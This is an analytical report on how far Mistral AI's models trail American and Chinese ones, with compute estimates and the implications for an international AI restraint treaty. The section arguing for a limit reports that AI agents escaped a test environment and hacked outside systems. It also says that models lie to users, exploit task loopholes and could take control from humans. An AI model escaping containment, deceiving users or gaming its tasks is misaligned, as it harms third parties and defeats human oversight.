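# Mistral AI's distance from the frontier and what Europe would give up in an AI treaty

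## Mistral, frontier AI and the idea of limiting it by treaty

Mistral AI is a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots and writes software. Three French researchers founded it in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google's DeepMind laboratory, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta (Fortune, 2025). Mensch is now chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. The company sells to businesses and governments. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* gives its mission as making frontier AI "open to all". Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October 2026. The strongest models are American, and Chinese ones are some months behind. Semafor counts Mistral as the only European firm "anywhere near the frontier".

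Some scientists, politicians and heads of AI companies want a restraint treaty, an agreement between states to limit the training, capability or release of the most advanced AI systems. Such a treaty would need Europe's signature. What Europe would give up by signing depends on what Mistral can build and on how one defines "frontier".

### How a large model is made

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

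Most of the adjustment to a model's parameters traditionally happens in pre-training. The model works through trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from websites, books and computer code. It predicts each next token, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a piece of software. An automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

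Developers can keep improving a model for some time after pre-training ends. Reinforcement learning used to be a fairly minor last step in training, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it has become more important relative to pre-training, and so has "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses when it runs, which developers can increase to get better answers. Mistral's Large 4 was still undergoing reinforcement learning when the company opened a preview of it on 6 October, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) quotes Mistral as seeing "no signs of saturation" in that run.

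Large 4 has about one trillion parameters but uses only about a twentieth of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Large 4 has 128 experts. At each step it uses four of them and one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so roughly 52 billion parameters are active. (Mistral gave the figure as 49 billion at the preview.) Its predecessor, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

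Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

If a developer trained a model with 52 billion active parameters on a hypothetical 20 trillion tokens, the rule would give 6 × (5.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to this.

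Training compute interests diplomats as well as engineers because outsiders may be able to check it. Capability is harder to inspect, since the results depend on which tests are run and how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states could locate those chips and monitor their use. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

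After training a model, the developer decides whether to release its weights, the list of numbers that training produced. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send in questions and get answers back. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 online on 29 October, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Models released in this way have open weights. The licence for Large 4 still requires a company to make a separate commercial agreement with Mistral if it wants to offer the model to others as a service. The model is also not easy to run at home, since the examples in its documentation all use eight graphics processors. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* points out that many Chinese models have open weights too, while the top American ones tend to be closed.

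### Behind the frontier and above the line

"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes after reviewing several. Most of them compare a model with other models. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 applied the term to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a broader definition, which covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Definitions can also compare models by the compute used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines "frontier-connected" thresholds,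 which would cover any new model whose training compute is within, for example, a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

These differences matter for a company in Mistral's position, because a model nine months behind the best would count as frontier AI under the one-year test but not under the Seoul test.

Under all of these definitions, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. The best model of January 2025 is now far from the frontier because other models have overtaken it. A frontier model is therefore a general-purpose model at or close to the highest capability anyone has reached by a given date. A near-frontier model is clearly weaker than the best of its date but stronger than the best of a year or two before.

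A model's danger depends on its absolute capability, whatever anyone else has built. A model that can talk a novice through making a dangerous virus can still do so after a better model appears. Governments can also set an absolute threshold in FLOP, such as 10^25 or 10^26, as a proxy for the capability they worry about. A model can be far behind the frontier and still exceed such a threshold.

Some real models are in this position. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and they list two models that exceed that limit: China's DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Neither was the best model of its time. The training run in the example above would also exceed the limit, by a factor of six.

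Cyberattacks illustrate the same point for capability rather than compute. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer that reaches the same level a year later will have an equally capable tool. That tool may do less damage, because defenders will have had a year to fix the weaknesses it can find. The level of capability that counts as dangerous can therefore shift somewhat, but a model is not harmless just because it arrives late. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards for that reason. This doesn't show that Large 4 is as dangerous as Mythos, but it does mean that a company behind the frontier already has to consider how dangerous its models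 are in absolute terms.

Fixed FLOP limits also weaken over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute each year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow stronger models in 2027 than in 2025. Finke (2026) acknowledges in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use.

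### Why a limit, and why it would have to include Europe

The argument for limiting advanced AI starts from the claim that its developers cannot control what they are trying to build. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can give a model a goal by editing its billions of parameters, and that current models sometimes lie to their users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A system far more capable than people, with goals that nobody chose, could permanently take control from humans and perhaps kill everyone. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would far exceed the risks that governments accept from nuclear power, for example.

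Events in 2026 brought this argument wider attention. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. Developers warned there of systems that escape human control, of biological weapons and of power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

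Mensch has dismissed American AI executives' talk of an existential threat as self-serving, Cybernews reports. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* also mentions observers who think the leading companies want regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable, but Mensch has an interest too, since a limit on advanced AI would bind Mistral, whose business depends on catching up. And not everyone who gives the warning profits from it. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter in July asking Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance, which would probably not raise the value of any shares they hold.

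Fortune (2026) reported that the employees wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify, with the same rules for every company at the same time. States face much the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving field. Finke works with a similar American lead, about seven months, and adds that states that look harmless today are also a reason to worry, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took only around four months. A country that can buy the chips might not stay far behind for long.

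Europe is a plausible "next closest" place. It has a developer near the frontier, as well as capital, researchers and data centres, which a foreign company could also use for a training run that its own government had forbidden. Finke assumes that the NATO states sign together with China, which brings in most of the EU, including France and Germany. The Netherlands would matter even without Mistral, because Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips and on what goes into making them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They expect the United States and China to lead the agreement and most other states to follow, with sanctions held in reserve for those that refuse. Europe might well be asked to sign a treaty written largely by others.

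### What exists in December 2026

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the training, capability or release of advanced AI, though there are several appeals for one.

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and the leaders of about 20 countries backed it, but the United States and China did not. The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Such thresholds come close to the absolute sense of "frontier", but the statement is not binding and does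 not specify them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. It also does not explicitly call for a slowdown. At the Security Council two days later, the French foreign minister asked for an international framework and the United States opposed a global regulator.

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published on 9 November. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, among other things, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document lacks enforcement power. UN member states apparently had no framework for managing AI risks two weeks later, when the secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them to develop one within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral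 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

States have yet to negotiate a treaty, and people who look at the same facts disagree about what Europe would give up under one. Some hold that Europe has no frontier capability and would therefore give up nothing by promising not to build any. Others fear that a treaty would lock Europe into second place for as long as it lasted. Both camps define the frontier relative to the leading models. In absolute terms, Mistral could be well behind the leaders and still have, or soon have, models above whatever limit a treaty set. Europe's loss also has to be measured against where it would probably get to without a treaty, with Mistral's position today as only the starting point.

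## How far Mistral's models trail American and Chinese ones

Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best American models, on a widely used index of AI capability. But it is the best model from outside the United States and China, and it can do roughly what the best American models could do six months before its release. How far behind it appears depends on whether the gap is measured by score, rank or time.

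The score gap is the difference in points between two models on the same test. It depends heavily on the test, since two models can be 3 points apart on an easy one and 30 apart on a hard one. Rank is a model's place in a list ordered by score. Rank doesn't show the size of the gaps, so a model in fifth place may be just behind the leader or far behind. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and the first Mistral model to match it. The lag is probably the most useful measure for a treaty, because it indicates how long Europe would need to reach the leaders' current level. It is also the hardest to measure, because old and new models have to be scored on the same scale.

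### What the Intelligence Index tests

Most comparisons rely on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs its own tests on each model. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

The largest test of knowledge work has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. The model has thousands of files to search and up to 500 steps per task. Smaller tests in the category cover office software and long professional documents. In the coding category, models change real open-source software and are graded on whether its maintainers would accept the change. They also carry out tasks in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The science category consists of research work in a terminal and difficult physics problems. The general category has 3,000 factual questions,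 with some credit for not making up answers, and 1,000 very hard questions from many subjects.

Nearly all of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index are in English. Mistral advertises Large 4 in its documentation as fluent in more than 160 languages, but multilingual ability does not count toward the model's index score because Artificial Analysis measures it separately.

### Why 38 became 26

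Large 4 scored 38 when Mistral opened the preview on 6 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*. That score was on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis launched version 5 three weeks later, and its *Mistral* page now lists the model at 26, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

Large 4 appeared to get worse in those three weeks because the test changed. On version 5 of the index, the finished model scores 26, slightly above the preview's 25. Artificial Analysis replaced half of the index by weight, dropping a test of office tasks, a scientific programming test, a test of long documents and an older set of hard questions. The biggest additions were FrontierCode 2.0, the test that uses the software maintainers' standard, and Terminal-Bench-Science, at 15% each.

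These additions test Large 4 where it is weakest. Raschka (2026), an engineer who keeps a gallery of open models, lists its scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, so coding and science together contribute (18.9 + 13.0) / 4, or about 8 of the 26 points.

Version 5 also relies much more on private test sets and hidden answers, which now carry 60% of the weight, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. IT之家 concludes that the new version removed the resulting inflation in scores. That may be right, but the new tests also contain more long practical tasks, and the same drop in scores could occur because the best closed models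 are better at those.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 fell by 13 points, from 45 to 32, the same drop as the Large 4 preview. IT之家 reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. So Mistral roughly kept its distance from GLM-5.3 but lost ground to the leading American model.

### Large 4 among its competitors

The table compares Large 4 with American and Chinese models on both versions of the index. The last column shows the Progress Index, a separate scale on which Artificial Analysis rates models of different ages.

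| Model | Developer | Weights | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | – | – | 368 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 58 | 58 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | open | – | 46 | 337 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | – | 36 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | open | 46 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 45 | 32 | – |
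| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | open | 44 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, China | open | 42 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | open | 39 | 32 | – |
| **Mistral Large 4** | Mistral, France | open | 38 (preview) | 26 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, US | closed | 38 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek, China | open | 36 | – | – |

Large 4 is 32 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 5. A point on the index is not a fixed amount of ability, so this doesn't mean that Large 4 is less than half as capable. Comparing it with cheaper American options is more informative. Users can set how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into a task, and IT之家 reports a 23-point spread between its lowest and highest settings. At the lowest setting, it would therefore score about 35 and cost $0.98 per task, while Large 4 scores 26 and costs $2.06. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, also beats Large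 4 by 10 points.

Mistral also trails Chinese models on cost. On version 4.3.2, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about the same size as Large 4, scored 8 points more than the Large 4 preview and cost $0.13 per task, against $1.13 at list price for Mistral's model. The gap is partly because Large 4 needed 200 million output tokens to complete the index, while the median for comparable models was 81 million. On version 5, the finished model costs half as much per task as the preview and takes 15 minutes instead of 25.

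Reports have placed Large 4 anywhere from fifth to eighth among open models, probably in large part because they count different things. Tom's Hardware's figures put five open models from four Chinese developers ahead of it, which makes Mistral fifth among developers and Large 4 sixth among models, though Tom's Hardware writes "at least five", so there may be more. Large 4 dropped another place when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and one further model or variant would make it eighth. All of these counts are consistent with Artificial Analysis' verdict that Large 4 is the most intelligent model from outside the US and China, though it has few competitors there.

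### Counting the months

One way to estimate the lag is to find the first Chinese and the first American model to reach Large 4's score of 38 on version 4.3.2, dated 6 October 2026.

Kimi K3 scores 44 on the same version. Moonshot announced it on 16 July (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), 82 days, or 2.7 months, before 6 October. Z.ai had released an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In August, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 were level at 53 on the version of the index then in use (Willison, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scores 36 on version 4.3.2, so GLM-5.2 would probably score about 36 too, just short of Large 4. If that counts as a match, the lag is 112 days, or 3.7 months. Mistral was about three to four months behind the first Chinese model at its level.

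GLM-5.2 also serves as a bridge to the American models. In a comparison of each leading open model with the earliest closed model of equal score, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months before it. That puts GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, at a level slightly below Large 4's. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, was out by the end of April. It then scored 60 on version 4.0, six points more than the best open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and it had very probably passed the level that Large 4 reached in October. So the first American model to get there dates from somewhere between early March and late April:

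- early March to 6 October: about 7 months
- late April to 6 October: about 5 months.

This calculation links versions of the index through models that scored the same on one version, and assumes those models would score about the same on another. Comparing raw points across versions would be worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 63 after a minor update to the index in August.

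The Progress Index can be used to check the estimate of five to seven months without relying on GLM-5.2. Raschka uses it to measure how long after a closed model each open model of equal score appeared, and Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises the results. Kimi K3's weights came out 95 days after the first closed model to match it. If they came out soon after the July announcement, an American model had reached Kimi K3's level by the second half of April. Large 4 is weaker than Kimi K3, so American models must have reached Large 4's level by then at the latest, which fits the estimate.

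Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rougher check. Epoch combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score, using models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best models by three months on average, and by September it estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Adding Mistral's lag of three to four months behind China gives a total of six to eight months. Adding lags like this is crude, but the result roughly matches the earlier estimate.

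All of these figures could be too favourable to Mistral. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds the open ones 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Version 4.3.2 relied less on private questions than version 5 does. If Large 4 falls a further 4 months behind on private tests, as the open models did, its lag would be 9 to 11 months. Version 5 would be better suited to testing this, but Globaia points out that Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models on it, leaving out the spring models the test would need.

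Large 4 was five to seven months behind the best American models when it was released, and the gap has grown since. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI its GPT-6.2 models, while Mistral has not replaced Large 4. By early December, Large 4 was seven to nine months behind. It still counts as frontier AI under the one-year test, though its lag could be close to a year if measured with private tests. It never counted as frontier AI under the Seoul test.

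Lags of this size also occur outside Europe. Amazon has far more money than Mistral, and its open-weight model Ergo appeared 175 days behind the closed models on the Progress Index. Large 4's lag is roughly 180 to 240 days, counted in a similar way from the release of its weights on 29 October.

### From Mixtral to Large 4

No edition of the Intelligence Index covers Mistral's whole history, so any comparison for the early years has to rely on what Mistral and others wrote at the time.

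Mistral became widely known in December 2023 with Mixtral, a small mixture-of-experts model with open weights. Mistral said it matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which was then a year old. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which led Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Review 2024 Highlights*, several companies caught up with GPT-4 in 2024. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July of that year and reported that it matched GPT-4o, which was only two months older, on programming tests. If that was accurate, it is the closest Mistral has come to the frontier, at least in programming.

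Mistral took more than 16 months to release its next Large model. By then OpenAI and others had trained their models to reason at length before answering, which helps greatly with mathematics and code. Large 3, released on 2 December 2025, answered directly. The Decoder reported that it ranked second among open non-reasoning models on LMArena, where users vote on answers, but that DeepSeek had released a clearly improved model one day earlier. A post reproduced by OKX gives Large 3 a score of 23 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. The leaders reached 50 in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*.

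From this point the gap can be tracked on a single scale for a few months at a time. On version 4.0, Mistral was 27 points behind the leader in January. In March it released Small 4, a much smaller model that could reason, which scored 27, more than Large 3. By the end of April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 60, so the gap had widened to 33 points even with Small 4.

Large 4 then closed a good part of the gap. On version 4.3.2 of the index, the one in use in October, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* gives Large 3 only 9 points and the Large 4 preview 38, so Mistral's deficit to Opus 5.5 fell from 49 points to 20. Version 5 has no score for Large 3. The best older Mistral model on that version is Medium 3.5, with 5 points, one more than Small 4. Compared with Medium 3.5, Large 4 cut the deficit from 53 points to 32.

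The gap is smaller than it was a year ago, but perhaps no smaller than in the summer of 2024. It narrows with each big Mistral release and widens again until the next one, while the American companies release more often. A forecast that starts from October 2026 will therefore be more favorable to Europe than one that starts from September.

### Law, aerial images and code

Large 4's scores vary a lot around its average. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports early results from Mistral in which the model beats Kimi K3 on a test of legal work by the software company Harvey and scores three times as high as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. In the same results, it also outdoes GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in finance. Astra is generally much stronger than Large 4, so the threefold lead probably has more to do with what the Harvey test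 rewards than with overall legal ability.

Mistral claims to surpass even the best closed models at locating objects in satellite and aerial images. The Dutch outlet IO+ reports a thin margin on Dense 200, a test of how well a model finds objects in pictures, with 42% for Large 4 and 41% for GPT-6 Astra.

Mistral's model trails the Chinese ones most in code. In Mistral's own early results, it scored below GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, IO+ reports a score of 41%, while Tom's Hardware cites 27% from Artificial Analysis' test of the preview. Different software around the model, or the three further weeks of training, could explain the difference. Both scores are well below the 67% of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads the test.

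In Raschka's breakdown, Large 4's coding score of 18.9 is weighted 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. That puts its FrontierCode score at about 13.5% if it scored 27% on Terminal-Bench, or about 4% if it scored 41%, compared with 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the same arithmetic, Large 4 scored at most about 22% on Terminal-Bench-Science, even if it failed every physics problem in the category. GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. These coding and science benchmarks matter more than those for law or aerial images to anyone worried about AI speeding up AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments.

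### A first place that depends on refusals

Mistral is proudest of its result in cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can reproduce and repair security flaws, and Mistral calls this the highest score of any model. Artificial Analysis measured the score independently, so it is sound. But two of the strongest American models scored almost nothing because they refused the tasks.

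Artificial Analysis combines this test with two others in its Cyber Index. Tom's Hardware gives these results:

| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 |
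| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

The scores in the last column match a plain average of the three tests, so we can estimate how much the refusals lowered them. If GPT-6 Astra had attempted CyberGym-E2E and done only as well as Luna, a weaker model in the same family, its Cyber Index would be (63 + 37 + 78) / 3, or 59, the highest in the table. On the two tests other than CyberGym-E2E, Large 4 has the lowest scores of all seven models.

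Mistral's claim to be among the top five on the Cyber Index is correct, though it acknowledges that the leading closed models score near zero because they refuse. Arthur Mensch went further and said that Large 4 was above the Chinese models in certain respects, "including cyber". That is true on CyberGym-E2E, where Large 4 beats MiMo-V2.6-Pro by three points, but MiMo is ahead on the other two tests and on the index.

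For a customer, a model that refuses a task can be as bad as one that can't do it. Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that some of Mistral's clients cannot use closed models to defend themselves because their access is limited or missing. The difference matters more for a treaty, because developers choose what their models refuse and can change it. A score of zero due to refusals is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models lack the capability. A capability ceiling based on scores like these would rank Large 4 above two models that are almost certainly better at hacking.

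### Models that outsiders have not tested

These comparisons measure each lag from one public release to another. The American companies also have unreleased models, and a model exists for some time before anyone can buy it. The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was holding back in April 2026. That month, the public ranking had GPT-5.5 at the top and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 three points behind, which understated Anthropic's position.

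The true lag is therefore the measured lag plus the time the first American model at Large 4's level spent inside its company before release, minus the time Large 4 spent inside Mistral. If OpenAI held GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for three months and Mistral held Large 4 for one, the true lag would be seven to nine months instead of the measured five to seven. These delays are hypothetical, and outsiders have no good way to measure the real ones.

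Mistral probably took little time to make its model public. Tom's Hardware, citing VentureBeat, gives the training time as roughly two months, and Mistral opened the preview before training had finished. A company trying to catch up has good reason to show what it has as soon as it can, whereas a leader can wait, and may want to if its model is dangerous. The public scores therefore probably make Mistral look closer to the frontier than it is.

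## Mistral's computing power and whether it could close the gap

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that most Chinese labs use two to three times as many, and that the biggest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million. If Mistral's building plans work out, it will soon have more chips than Lample thinks most Chinese labs have today. Catching the Americans would be harder, because even Mistral's goal for 2030 would only bring it to the low end of what he thinks the biggest companies have now.

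Better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips, and Mistral believes its methods are better. But the leading companies are also improving their methods, increasingly with the help of their own models.

### The chips behind Large 3 and Large 4

Developers train models on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips from the American company Nvidia. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took two months, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje*, and Mistral then did three weeks of reinforcement learning before it released the weights.

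The Large 4 cluster has only about a quarter more chips than the Large 3 cluster, but they are much faster. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H200 can do about 10^15 operations per second and a Blackwell GPU about 2.5 × 10^15. Multiplying by the number of chips gives 3.0 × 10^18 operations per second for the Large 3 cluster and 9.5 × 10^18 for the Large 4 cluster, roughly three times as many.

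The figure of 3,800 chips almost certainly refers to single GPUs, not Grace Blackwell units, which each join an ordinary processor to two GPUs. With 3,800 such units, Mistral would have 7,600 GPUs and twice the computing power, but the cluster seems to use too little electricity for that. Journal du Net puts it at about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip. A Blackwell GPU needs nearly 2 kilowatts once its share of the surrounding equipment is included, so a pair would need almost 4.

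### Two estimates of Large 4's training compute

Developers often don't report how much compute they used, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group estimates it. One can estimate Large 4's compute from either the hardware or the model.

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that speed they actually achieve (the utilisation) and by the training time. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Assuming 40% and 60 days:

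- 3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second = 9.5 × 10^18 operations per second at peak
- 9.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 = 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second in practice
- 60 days × 86,400 seconds = 5.2 × 10^6 seconds
- 3.8 × 10^18 × 5.2 × 10^6 = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The assumed 40% utilization is the weakest part of this estimate. It is reasonable for pre-training but probably too high for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating its attempts one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If utilization averaged 20% over the two months, the total would be 1.0 × 10^25. But the 60 days leave out the last three weeks, and including them at 40% would bring the total to 2.7 × 10^25.

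The model estimate uses the rule from earlier, 6 × active parameters × tokens, with 52 billion active parameters. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that Mistral's own count of 49 billion leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Using Mistral's count lowers the result by only about 6%. The number of training tokens matters far more, and it is unpublished. The earlier example assumed 20 trillion tokens, which gave about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 30 trillion, the rule gives 6 × (5.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

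Both results are less than half of the hardware estimate, but the rule covers only pre-training. Using 2 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training alone would have required about 64 trillion tokens, an unusually large amount. Pre-training more likely took only part of the two months. At 40% utilisation, 20 to 30 trillion tokens would have kept the cluster busy for 19 to 29 days, leaving at least a month for reinforcement learning, which Journal du Net describes as the heart of Mistral's recipe.

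A reasonable estimate for Large 4 is therefore 6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, most likely between 1 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. A published token count could shift this estimate. The range includes 10^25, a threshold that matters to regulators.

Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that training the first Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2024. Mistral's best model of 2026, Large 4, may have taken about as much, yet it is far stronger. That is good evidence that methods and data have improved a lot, but it also suggests that Mistral has been able to scale up very little while others did. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, also from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table *Compute-intensive models* gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That is 15 to 75 times as much as Large 4, which came out 20 months later.

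Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if the trend continues. Mistral's Large 4 is almost certainly below that threshold.

### Sites that exist and sites that are plans

Mistral's announcements mix working data centres with plans for the end of the decade. Companies usually describe data centres by their electrical power, since power limits how many chips a site can run.

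| Site or goal | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained Large 4, France | about 10 MW | running |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | due to open during 2026 |
| EcoDataCenter, Sweden | 23 MW | under construction |
| Mistral's capacity across Europe | 200 MW | goal for the end of 2027 |
| Campus AI, France | 1.4 GW | announced, for before 2030 |
| Mistral's total capacity | up to 1 GW | goal for 2030 |

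The site near Paris matters most for the next year or two. It is designed to hold 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, an improved version of Blackwell, and to both train and run models. Reports have given different opening dates. In April, IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) gave the second quarter, while Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* gave the second half of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Timothée Lacroix expected Mistral to have 50 MW of its own computing power that summer.

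Delays like this are normal for Mistral. Lample complained to Journal du Net about the time between raising money, buying chips and receiving them. In October 2026, the chips Mistral bought with its previous funding round, in September 2025, were still some weeks from delivery. That wait of about 13 months is longer than Large 4's lag behind the American models.

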